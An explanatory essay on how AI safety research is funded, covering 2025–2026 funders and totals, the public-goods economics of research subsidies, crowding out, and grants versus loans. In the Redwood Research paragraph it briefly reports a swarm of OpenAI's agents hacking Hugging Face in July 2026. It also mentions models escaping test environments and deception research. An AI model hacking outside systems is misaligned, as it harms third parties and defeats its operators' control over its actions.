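# Funding public-good AI safety research and verifying how grant money is spent

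## What is being paid for, and who pays now?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a system acting against its operators' wishes. The companies that build the systems do part of this work. Much of the rest is done by universities, charities, small firms and government institutes that will never sell what they find, so someone else has to pay for salaries and computing. Going by the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grant-making platform, the field's main private funders gave roughly half a billion dollars in 2025. They expect to give about three times as much in 2026, though some of the increase will go to risks other than AI.

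### Research, evaluation and audit

Research, in the narrow sense, produces new findings. A project might look for a way to detect deception in a language model by reading the model's internal activity while it answers. The money goes mainly on salaries and computing power. Mercor, a company with a platform of hired experts, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026 that will cover researchers' hours, fees for querying commercial models, conference stipends and the experts' time. Individual awards can be small. A 2026 call for proposals on multi-agent safety from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others offered up to $300,000 in its lower tier and up to $1 million in its upper tier, spread over one to two years. The research seldom earns income to offset these costs, because developers can use a published method without paying, and a team that keeps its method secret loses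 the outside scrutiny that would give anyone a reason to trust it.

Evaluation capacity is the staff, tests, computing power and model access needed to measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves. The money pays for engineers to write test tasks, computing time to run a model through them many times, and isolated machines where a model can attempt a break-in without reaching a real target. It also pays for the staff time and legal work needed to get access to a model before release, or to a version without its safeguards. Developers pay for some testing, but the people who would most like an independent measurement, such as regulators and the general public, rarely pay for it. The costs continue between model releases because tests stop being informative once new models score near the top.

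Audit capacity is the staff, standards and access needed to check a developer's safety claims and practices against evidence. Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. An auditor would ask for the logs, interview the engineers and sample incidents to see what happened after each alarm. That takes people with security training, secure rooms for confidential material, and an agreed standard for adequate monitoring. A company may pay a fee for its own audit, but nobody pays one for drafting the standard or training the auditors. Fees also won't fund audits of companies that don't want them.

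In practice one organisation often does all of this. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes Redwood Research, a safety organisation that received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger is not neutral about the value of his own grants, but the order of events supports a narrower point, that the staff and skills had to be in place before the incident for anyone to call on them.

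### What makes something a public good

Economists call something a public good if it is both non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable means that nobody can easily shut out people who have not paid.

A published test method is a public good because any number of laboratories can use it and its inventors cannot charge them for it. The test questions can be excludable, however. If they leak into the data developers use to train their models, the scores become much less informative, so evaluators sometimes publish the method but withhold the questions.

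A private audit report meets only the non-rivalry test. A hundred people can read it as easily as one, but the company that ordered it can refuse to share it. Economists call this a club good. Strangers may still benefit from the audit if the company repairs a fault that would have hurt them. A benefit that work brings to people who didn't pay for it is called a spillover.

A company's internal safety work is harder to classify. The knowledge is non-rival, but secrecy makes it excludable, and the company recovers part of the cost if customers prefer a model that behaves reliably. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own work in roughly these terms in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It says it keeps research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) in the company because that work has for-profit value as well as public benefit.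 A result becomes a public good if the company publishes it.

Both tests concern the product of the work. The inputs are private goods, because an hour an auditor spends at one company can't be spent at another. Somebody has to pay for those hours, and markets tend to supply too few of them when the product is free to all, which is the usual economic case for a subsidy.

### Grants, loans, contracts, equity and prizes

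A funder can pay for the same project in several ways, and they differ most in who bears the loss if the work fails.

A grant is money given for a purpose and not repaid if the recipient meets the conditions. If the research leads nowhere, the funder has lost the money and the researchers owe nothing. A borrower must repay a loan, usually with interest, even if the project fails, so the borrower bears the loss, or the lender does if the borrower goes bankrupt. A contract is a purchase of specified work. If the price is fixed, a contractor who fails to deliver absorbs the cost; if the buyer has agreed to reimburse expenses, the buyer does. An investor who buys equity, a share in a company, takes part of the gain if the company does well, but has no right to repayment and can lose the whole investment. A prize goes to whoever has already succeeded, so the competitors bear the risk of working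 without being paid.

Manifund's profiles list grants, equity and prizes, but no loans. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, gives nonprofits grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, is offering $5–20 million in prize money for starting inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment. By September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in prizes for research that already existed.

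### One grant from application to closure

Grants are the most common of these arrangements, and they usually follow the same steps. For example, three researchers at a new charity might want $150,000 to spend a year building a test for deception.

They begin with an application that sets out the work, the people and the budget. The time it takes to apply and get a decision depends heavily on the funder. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, estimates that an application of this size takes about 45 minutes, and it gives a decision in about four weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. Most applicants fail. For example, a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, a programme under Manifund, funded 33 projects from 581 applications. Several of the largest funders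 mostly choose grantees through their own research, so the three might never get to apply to them.

If the funder approves the grant, it signs an agreement with the charity. The agreement sets the amount, the period, the reports due, and whether the money is only for this project or for anything in the charity's mission. Some funders add their own terms. For a call that closed in October 2026, the Foresight Institute capped overheads at 10% and required all funded work to be open-source. If the researchers were not part of a charity, a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that receives and administers grants for others) could sign in their place.

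Funders may pay a grant as one sum, in instalments or by reimbursing bills. The choice affects how much they can withhold if something goes wrong. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced days earlier, after objecting to the grantee's public statements. The donors declined to pay the remainder, but an advance had already been paid.

During the year the researchers pay wages and computing bills, keep records, and ask for the funder's consent to any change of plan that the agreement covers. They then report on what they did and what they spent. When the grant closes, the funder accepts the final report, the charity returns any unspent money or gets permission to keep it, and both sides may begin to discuss renewal.

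### The main private funders

The table gives Manifund's totals as of 1 November 2026. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Allocation to all catastrophic risks, not AI alone |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Over $130M in grants close to final in June |
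| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (estimate) | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | Ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M (estimate) | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (estimate) | Its own forecast for its first round |
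| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | No published total |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M (estimate) | BlueDot, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund |

Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It accounts for about 70% of the 2025 column, though that share is uncertain. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient itself gives a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. The public lists also omit a $160 million grant, announced in July 2026, to an organisation named Resolution.

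The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can give far more than it has so far. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the 2025 restructuring, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. By November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June as nearly final.

Different rows of the table can count the same dollar. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which also makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund. Moskovitz contributed $29 million and the investor Jaan Tallinn $34 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and both also back Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, but the field still has fewer independent sources of money than the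 table has rows.

### Government money

Governments pay by running their own institutes and by making grants to outsiders. Manifund lists one grant programme, AI Forge, run jointly by DARPA (the US defence research agency) and the National Science Foundation. It offers American universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. Britain's AI Security Institute has the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nobody has published the individual shares, so it is impossible to say how much of the fund is public money.

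A count of individually published awards must be missing a large part of philanthropic funding. Some people in the field believe, based on this count, that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The count includes about $310 million in government funding, accumulated over several years: about $159 million for the AI Security Institute, $74 million for ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research), and about $76 million for programmes in Canada, the United States and Australia combined. Coefficient's two public lists for 2025 alone exceed both that total and the $335 million that the count finds from all funders between 2024 and the middle of 2026.

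The claim therefore looks wrong for 2025 and 2026. Totals for those years don't show who was ahead in 2023, and a full comparison would need the institutes' annual budgets, because much of that money goes to their own staff and never appears as a grant. Even those budgets would be an imperfect measure of capacity. Berger told Smith that the government institutes have had a hard time retaining people.

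### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

A new fund could far exceed the yearly totals in the table, or could contribute nothing to safety research. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The baseline is $83 a share, the price at which the shares first sold in November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The first 50% rise would bring the price to about $124.50.

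Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026), citing the prospectus, puts the 5% at 846,840,960 shares. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which made the shares worth about $75 billion, or some forty times the total of the table's 2026 column. Accounts differ on whether the Fund already has them. Infobae reports that the company has transferred the shares, while WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published after the stock-market debut, still describes the 5% as a plan.

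The value of the stake also doesn't determine how much will be spent each year. An American private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment annually, which on $75 billion would be nearly $4 billion. Anthropic instead chose a limited liability company that it wholly owns, which has no such requirement, according to an Associated Press report from October carried by Boston 25 News. The same report says the company had not yet decided which kinds of organisation will receive money, who will choose them, how shares will be turned into cash, or how much it will disclose to the public. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving. It also plans a public-benefit report and has promised more detail on governance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, but disclosure is largely voluntary under this legal form.

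It is also unclear whether any of the money will go to AI safety. The example Anthropic gives of a use for the Fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's staff may be a more immediate source of safety funding. The company matches their donations of shares, and TechCrunch interviews reported by UA.News suggest that much of this giving will go to safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations by evidence of impact. However, many of these employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

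## Why would too little safety research be funded without subsidy?

Economists worked out the case for subsidising research in three papers between 1954 and 1962. Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) gave a rule for how much of a public good a society should buy. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explained why companies left to themselves would do too little research. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, traces the underlying idea to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science.

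### Samuelson's condition

With an ordinary good such as bread, the amounts that two people eat add up to what the bakery made, so X₁ + X₂ = X. With a public good each person has the use of the whole amount, so X₁ = X and X₂ = X, as Samuelson wrote in a passage reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*. This changes the rule for how much to produce. A baker should go on baking until one more loaf costs as much as it is worth to the person who eats it. When everyone benefits from the same extra unit, the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of all their benefits:

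MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (what one more unit is worth to them), n is the number of people, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. Society should keep providing more of the good until the two sides are equal.

Suppose ten AI developers would each gain $2 million from a new method of testing models for deception. The method costs $8 million to build, and once someone has published it, all ten can use it. A developer that built it alone would lose $6 million, so none does. Yet together they would gain $20 million, which is $12 million more than the cost.

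The same rule determines when to stop spending. Suppose another $5 million would improve the method enough to be worth an extra $600,000 to each developer. Those gains total $6 million, so the improvement is worth funding. If the next $5 million would add only $300,000 each, or $3 million in total, that further improvement isn't worth funding.

If the ten developers split the cost, each would pay $800,000 and come out $1.2 million ahead. But if one refuses, the other nine can still build the method for about $890,000 each, and the one that refused gets its $2 million benefit without paying. Any group of five or more gains by going ahead, so each developer can hope to benefit while the others pay, which economists call free-riding. A contract that takes effect only if all ten sign would remove that hope, but someone has to organise it, and every developer has a reason to claim that the method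 is worth little to it and bargain for a smaller share. Samuelson also saw that people who expect to pay according to their stated benefit will understate it.

The result depends on how the benefits are spread among developers. If one developer stood to gain $9 million, it would build the method without a subsidy, and the other nine would use it free. The sum also excludes benefits to people who don't develop AI. If better testing spared the public another $30 million of harm, the total benefit would be $50 million, and the ten developers would spend too little even if they coordinated.

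### Why companies do too little research

Samuelson's theory applies to public goods in general, including lighthouses, but Nelson asked what is special about research. He started from the fact that nobody can predict what basic research will be good for, so a company that pays for it may find that the useful result falls in another company's line of business. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) looked back at the argument and stood by most of it. He repeats in the abstract that basic research may help an unpredictable but often large range of inventions, and that its results should therefore be in the public domain.

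In 1959 he had partly accepted the common view that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but his study of the transistor changed his mind. A device built at Bell Laboratories amplified a signal, though not in the way its makers had predicted, and trying to explain this led William Shockley to a new theory of semiconductors. A good deal of AI safety research also starts from unexpected behavior in a working model, so the label "basic" or "applied" is a poor guide to which safety projects need a subsidy.

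His other mistake was to assume that nobody could patent the findings of basic research. By 2006 he could cite a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells, and that antibody is useful mainly for further research. Such patents let discoverers charge for their findings, but also let them stop other researchers from using those findings.

Arrow expected too little research to be done because it is risky, its results are hard to own, and reusing those results costs almost nothing. He thought the shortfall would be greatest for the most basic work.

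The risk would matter less if researchers could insure against failure, but a scientist who collects a payment when a project fails has less reason to make it succeed. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though imperfectly. By that reasoning, risk should deter the biggest AI developers less than it deters a three-person charity.

Information is hard to own because using it reveals it to others. Arrow imagined a laboratory that discovers, after elaborate tests, that some metal resists high heat. To be paid for every use of this discovery, the laboratory would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, and also any inventor who goes on to test chemically similar metals. Selling the information privately is no easier, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to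 pay. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies study of public support for computing research, argues that even a failed sale gives something away, because general information about a discovery can be commercially valuable. For example, if an AI developer hears that a rival has found a reliable sign of deception inside a model, it learns where to look for one itself.

Arrow's third reason applies even if the inventor manages to charge. Suppose one of the ten developers builds the testing method and licenses it for $1.5 million. The other nine will pay, but a university group that would gain $100,000 from the method won't, even though letting the group use it would cost nothing. The more successfully inventors charge for their work, the fewer people use it. Arrow concluded that a government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to finance research.

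Companies can't free-ride entirely on each other's research, so they will do some of their own just to keep up. The economist Philippe Aghion describes the idea of absorptive capacity, which is that a company can exploit its competitors' knowledge only by doing research itself. For example, a developer with no interpretability team would struggle to use a rival's interpretability paper.

### How large the gap is

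Theory predicts that too little research will be funded, but not how large the shortfall will be. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimates its size for about 700 American companies between 1981 and 2001. When one company does more research, others that use similar technology can learn from it, but others that sell similar products may lose customers. To separate these effects, the paper measures closeness in technology by the fields in which companies held patents, and closeness in the market by the industries in which they made their sales. This works because many companies are close in one sense and far apart in the other. Good opportunities could also lead many companies to do more research at once, so the paper uses changes in federal and state tax credits, which alter the price of research for reasons unconnected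 with those opportunities.

They found that an extra dollar of research raised the investing company's own output by about 21 cents a year and total output by about 55 cents, so society gained more than twice as much as the company that paid. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and put the ratio at about four to one.

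These estimates support the general argument, but they are not reliable multipliers for an AI safety budget. They measure output, while the main product of safety research is prevented harm, which doesn't appear in any company's sales, so the true gap could be wider. Other differences suggest it could be narrower. Bloom and his co-authors found lower social returns for smaller companies, which tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn, and some safety research is a niche of that kind. The companies in the data also chose projects under commercial pressure, which a charity funded by grants doesn't face. And if safety funding triples in a year, as funders' forecasts imply, the next dollar may go to a weaker project than the last.

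### Which safety work fits the argument

Companies have strong reasons to pay for some safety work themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Hallucination annoys customers and keeps businesses from using AI where mistakes are expensive, so a developer that fixed it would win sales. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of investment in preventing frequent accidents that hurt the customer. Competition produces much less investment in preventing rare catastrophes that mostly hurt other people, because a company can't easily show a buyer that it has made an unlikely disaster even less likely.

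Trout's evidence that companies neglect such catastrophes is suggestive. He cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the combined share hardly changed, but fewer people answered "much more". However, respondents can ask for more of something without giving anything up, and the press reports date from 2024 and 2025. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and he proposes compulsory insurance, though he states that his employer did not pay for the research.

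Arrow's argument fits exploratory research well. Trout separates this research from refinements of existing training methods, which companies already make to improve their products. All of Arrow's reasons apply to, for example, a project to design an AI system with mathematically provable safety properties, because the project would have large upfront costs, an uncertain result, and findings that any competitor could read.

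Shared benchmarks, the standard tests on which people compare models, are another example. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this underinvestment in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A benchmark's producer can capture a fraction α of its social value. Society should keep improving the benchmark until the extra value equals the extra cost, but the producer stops once α times the extra value equals the extra cost. In the example of the ten developers, a developer captures $2 million of a $20 million benefit, so α is 0.1, and it would pay only for improvements worth at least ten times their cost to society. The underinvestment follows from the assumption that α is below one, and Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α.

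Their explanation of why the expense recurs is better supported. A question can distinguish between leading models only if it is near the limit of what they can do, so as models improve, writing new questions takes rarer experts. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language test, within eighteen months of its release. Data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation, give some idea of what scarce judgment costs. The premium workers earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter. These wages cover many kinds of tasks on one company's platform, so they support the claim that difficult questions are expensive but don't show how much a benchmark costs.

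Esposito and Zhang add that developers have a reason to pay for benchmarks on which their own models do well. The shortage is therefore of independent benchmarks. They recommend keeping the questions private, but the published scores would still inform everyone.

The public-good argument may fit published evaluations of particular models best. A developer benefits from learning privately that its model helps people attack computer networks, because it can then fix the fault, but it may lose by telling customers and regulators. Publication can therefore hurt the developer even when it greatly benefits everyone else, and in that case no amount of cost-sharing among developers would get the result published.

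An industry can sometimes supply its own public good. Trout recounts how American nuclear operators realised, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, that a disaster at any plant would ruin the reputation of them all. They set up an industry body that raised safety standards at the worst plants as well as the best. AI developers similarly share a reputation. But the nuclear operators acted after an accident and with the backing of federal regulators, so the case gives little reason to expect AI developers to act in time to prevent a first accident.

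### When states free-ride on each other

Governments can fund the safety research that companies won't, but they also have an incentive to underfund it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a country pays for its own safety research while the protection extends across borders. Suppose a $100 million programme would reduce expected harm worldwide by $1 billion. A country that would suffer 5% of that harm would gain only $50 million, so it declines to pay. A country that would suffer 25% would gain $250 million and might fund the programme alone. The political economist Mancur Olson called actors in this position a privileged group.

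Rivalry between governments makes underfunding worse than free-riding alone would. A government may fear that while it spends on safety, a competitor will spend on weapons or more capable models. Both would be better off if they each invested in safety, but each is afraid to go first.

How bad free-riding gets depends on how countries' efforts combine. Some safety work, such as developing common standards for assessment, is cumulative, and each country can leave its share to others. Other work, such as finding a way to prove that software behaves as specified, needs to succeed only once for everyone to benefit, so it makes sense to concentrate money where success is most likely and make sure the result spreads. In other cases, the world is only as safe as its least careful jurisdiction. A rich country then can't protect itself by spending more at home, and may do better to pay for monitoring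 in a country that couldn't otherwise afford it.

The comparison with climate change or disease control has limits. Very few countries develop the most advanced AI, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that describing safety as everybody's responsibility may place too little responsibility on those few. Their paper sets out questions for research. It doesn't claim that an international fund would work or recommend any particular policy.

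### Objections to subsidy

A grant may replace money that someone would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole (2000), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of attempts to measure it. About a third of the 33 results they collected showed public money replacing private money on balance, and among studies of individual companies, nearly half did. Many of the studies could not properly account for funders picking promising companies, which might have done more research even without the money.

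Individual studies have reached opposite results. Scott Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that grants from an American programme for small businesses displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar, a result the review already included. More recently, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied whole industries in rich countries using changes in defence spending, which depend more on politics than on scientific promise. They found that a 10% rise in publicly funded research led companies to raise their own by about 5%. The results probably differ largely because the money paid for different things.

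In AI safety, crowding out is most likely when a grant pays for work that a developer needs for its own products. If 40 cents of each grant dollar replaces the developer's money, the grant adds only 60 cents of new work, and the developer can spend the 40 cents it saved on anything, including more capable models. Crowding out is less likely for independent benchmarks or exploratory university research, because no company was about to fund them. But other donors might have funded this work, and they can also withdraw when a larger funder arrives.

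Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, and people who worry about AI may not want to pay for that. Blomquist and colleagues list work that is fairly easy to separate from capabilities research, such as tools for detecting harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making models reliable, or on overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, is much harder to separate. Samuelson's condition can account for this because some of the benefits in the sum may be negative. If the ten developers' testing method also sped up risky systems enough to impose $15 million of expected harm on the public, its total benefit would fall from $20 million to $5 million, and it would no longer be worth spending $8 million on.

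In practice, the objection rules out less research than one might expect. Companies already have a reason to pay for work that makes models more useful, so a funder who avoids crowding out private spending will avoid much of that work anyway. The difficult cases are research that has no immediate commercial use but could have a large effect on capabilities later. Interpretability may be one of them. The funder has to judge whether to support such research, because the economic argument doesn't settle it.

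Many people think that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. The argument is economic as well as moral, because if donors pay for safety tests, building risky systems becomes cheaper and developers will build more of them. But who should pay is a separate question from whether the research is worth doing. A charge on developers could fund the same research that a charity funds now, and would remove the discount that developers get when donors pay. Until such a charge exists, the objection is a weaker reason for donors to stop, because then probably nobody would pay for the research and the public would bear the risk.

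Some critics accept all of this but doubt that funders can do better than the market. Arrow saw that an agency with no profits to guide it would struggle to decide how much to spend and how to prevent waste. He suggested that it look at average past returns, but these are hard to measure even for hybrid corn and nearly impossible to measure for work on disasters that haven't occurred. He also reported his colleague Charles Hitch's argument that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much.

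Hitch's comment on the paper describes how selection can go wrong. Before the Second World War, companies that wanted to sell the US Army a new aircraft built prototypes with their own money, and the Army flew them and bought the best. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force chose among drawings and paid the winner's costs. Since nobody could yet test the aircraft, companies made optimistic promises, and the Air Force tended to prefer the most optimistic ones. A grant application for AI safety research is more like a drawing than a prototype.

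People who argue for research funding often depend on it for their income. The Cato Institute notes that Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence science during the Second World War and then urged the federal government to keep funding research in peacetime, feared that the scientists he had recruited would disperse. It is fair to suspect similar self-interest in AI safety, where many of those who say the field needs more money would receive some of it.

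This affects how a subsidy should work, though it doesn't make the market's choices any better. Arrow recommended supporting a wide variety of studies at the start, when nobody knows which will succeed, and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. He also wanted industry, government and private philanthropy all to finance research institutes. AI safety funding is less diverse than that, as a single philanthropic funder provided most of the private money in 2025.

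### Other remedies for the same shortage

The case for subsidy is that too little safety research happens. This alone doesn't mean that someone should make a grant, because several other measures would also lead to more research.

Liability would make a developer pay for the harm its systems cause. In the example, the threat of lawsuits might raise one developer's gain from the testing method from $2 million to $9 million, and the developer would then build the method without a subsidy. This works only if a court can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. A company worth $10 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Liability also gives the developer no reason to share the method with its competitors.

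A regulation requiring all ten developers to test for deception would create demand at once. But each might then build its own method, at a total cost of $80 million, when a shared one would cost $8 million. A levy of $800,000 on each developer would pay for the shared method, if the collector spent the money well. Trout's compulsory insurance would work partly in this way. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, their premiums could fund research that would benefit them all. He concedes that an insurer would have no reason to support speculative new designs unrelated to the products it covers.

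Nelson came to think that economists had relied too much on "market failure" as an explanation. Showing that markets do something badly does not show why a university or a government would do it well. In his 1959 paper he had already preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research, because they have stronger reasons to publish. The case for grants also depends on what particular institutions do well. Liability and regulation act on companies that already have a product, so they do little for a researcher whose idea may not matter to any product for ten years, or for an outside group that wants to test a model against its developer's wishes. Someone has to fund this work in advance, without expecting to earn the money back.

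## Should the money be a grant or a loan?

A funder who pays for work in advance can still ask for the money back later. To repay, the borrower needs either income before the payments fall due or an asset it can sell for enough to clear the debt. Much AI safety work produces neither. A published test method earns nothing, and the team that wrote it has as its main asset its staff, who are free to leave.

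### Borrowing without revenue

Suppose a charity that evaluates AI models and publishes the results free of charge borrows $5 million at 4% interest, to be repaid in ten equal yearly payments. The standard formula for the yearly payment is

payment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where L is the sum lent, r is the interest rate and n is the number of payments. Here it comes to about $616,000. In the first year $200,000 of this is interest and the other $416,000 reduces the debt, and the interest part then shrinks each year. Over ten years the charity pays back $6.16 million.

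Since the charity has no revenue, it must raise those payments from donors. The donors still pay for the $5 million of work, but later and with $1.16 million of interest.

The delay need not cost the donors anything. If they can earn 4% on their investments, $5 million set aside today would cover all ten payments exactly. But the charity is in a weaker position than if it had received a grant, because it must raise $616,000 every year before it can pay salaries, and no donor has promised to provide the money.

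Postponing the grant could be useful if the work is urgent and money will be more plentiful later. Both may be true in AI safety, given the funders' forecasts and the shares that Anthropic's employees can't yet donate. But if a charity borrowed for this reason, its survival would depend on Anthropic's share price and on donors' intentions.

### How much of a loan is a gift

A concessional loan has easier terms than the market offers, so part of it is a gift. The grant element is the size of that part, as a share of the sum lent:

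grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ sum lent)

Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment of $500,000 due in a year is worth about $476,000 now, because that sum invested at 5% would grow to $500,000 by then. The same payment due in ten years is worth about $307,000 now.

If the $5 million loan were interest-free, the charity would repay $500,000 a year for ten years. At a 5% discount rate, those payments have a present value of $3.86 million, so the grant element is 1 − 3.86/5, or about 23%. The funder would in effect be giving away $1.14 million and lending the rest at the market rate. The table compares this with other loan terms at the same discount rate.

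| Terms for $5 million | Present value of repayments | Grant element |
|---|---|---|
| 4% interest, ten equal payments | $4.76M | 5% |
| No interest, ten equal payments | $3.86M | 23% |
| No interest, five extra years before the ten payments start | $3.03M | 39% |
| Grant | $0 | 100% |

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Raising the rate to 10% increases the grant element of the interest-free loan from 23% to 39%, so a funder can make the same loan look more generous by choosing a higher rate. The formula also assumes that the borrower repays. If there is a 30% chance that the charity repays nothing, the interest-free loan's expected cost to the funder is 46% of the sum lent.

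The grant element also shows why a loan is a poor remedy for spillovers. In the earlier example, a developer that built the $8 million testing method alone would lose $6 million. An interest-free loan for the whole cost would be worth about $1.8 million to the developer, which would still lose about $4.2 million and so wouldn't build the method.

Loans are better suited to projects that would pay for themselves but can't raise the cash. *Subsidies or loans?* (Huergo and Moreno, 2017) lists both poor returns for the company and trouble raising money as standard reasons for public support of company research. Lenders are wary of research because it mostly produces knowledge, which they can't easily seize and sell. A large enough grant can solve either problem, but a loan mainly solves the second.

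### The case for lending

The main attraction of a loan is that the funder can lend the money again. If a $5 million fund lost 10% of its money in each round of lending, it could eventually make $50 million of loans. With ten-year loans, however, the first five rounds would take 50 years and come to about $20 million. That would be of little use to a funder who thinks the next few years matter most for AI safety. A fund that made one-year loans could complete the same five rounds in five years.

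Recycling also does less good than it appears to if the borrower repays out of donations. Suppose the evaluation charity raises its $616,000 a year from people who would otherwise have given to other safety groups. The lender can then lend the money again, but those groups have lost the same amount.

Lending can also screen applicants, because people who must repay have a reason to turn down money for a project they privately doubt. Huergo and Moreno expect companies to be less willing to apply for a loan than for a grant when a project is very risky, because they would struggle to repay if it failed. This helps a funder who wants low-risk projects. But uncertainty about results is one of the reasons Arrow gave for subsidising research, so screening out risky projects may remove the ones that most need a subsidy. Lending also doesn't deter applicants who don't mind defaulting.

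A loan can make recipients more careful, as people often argue, but only if they believe the lender will collect. A philanthropist who lent to an evaluation charity because the world needs its work would be reluctant to close it down to recover the money, and the charity would probably know this. Huergo and Moreno expected low-interest loans to produce more innovation than equivalent subsidies, partly because the lender monitors projects more closely. The Spanish agency they studied checked that each project had met its technical objectives and spent its budget properly before paying out the full loan. A funder could make the same checks on a grant.

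### The case for giving

Failure is normal in research, and a loan makes it much more expensive for the researchers. Hottenrott and Richstein (2019), in *Start-up Subsidies*, set out a simple model of this. A project costs C. It succeeds with probability p and brings a benefit B, or fails and brings a much smaller benefit B′, often close to zero. The expected return under a grant is

p(B − C) + (1 − p)(B′ − C)

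Under a loan, the repayment obligation comes off both terms:

p(B − C − RPO) + (1 − p)(B′ − C − RPO)

The two returns differ by RPO, whatever the value of p. Hottenrott and Richstein conclude that grants encourage risky research in particular, but the equations show only that a loan makes every project less attractive. Loans deter risky research more because a successful project may provide the cash for repayment and a failed one usually won't, which the model leaves out. Suppose a $1 million project has a one-in-five chance of success. Four times out of five, researchers who borrowed for it would owe $1 million and probably have no income from the project to repay it.

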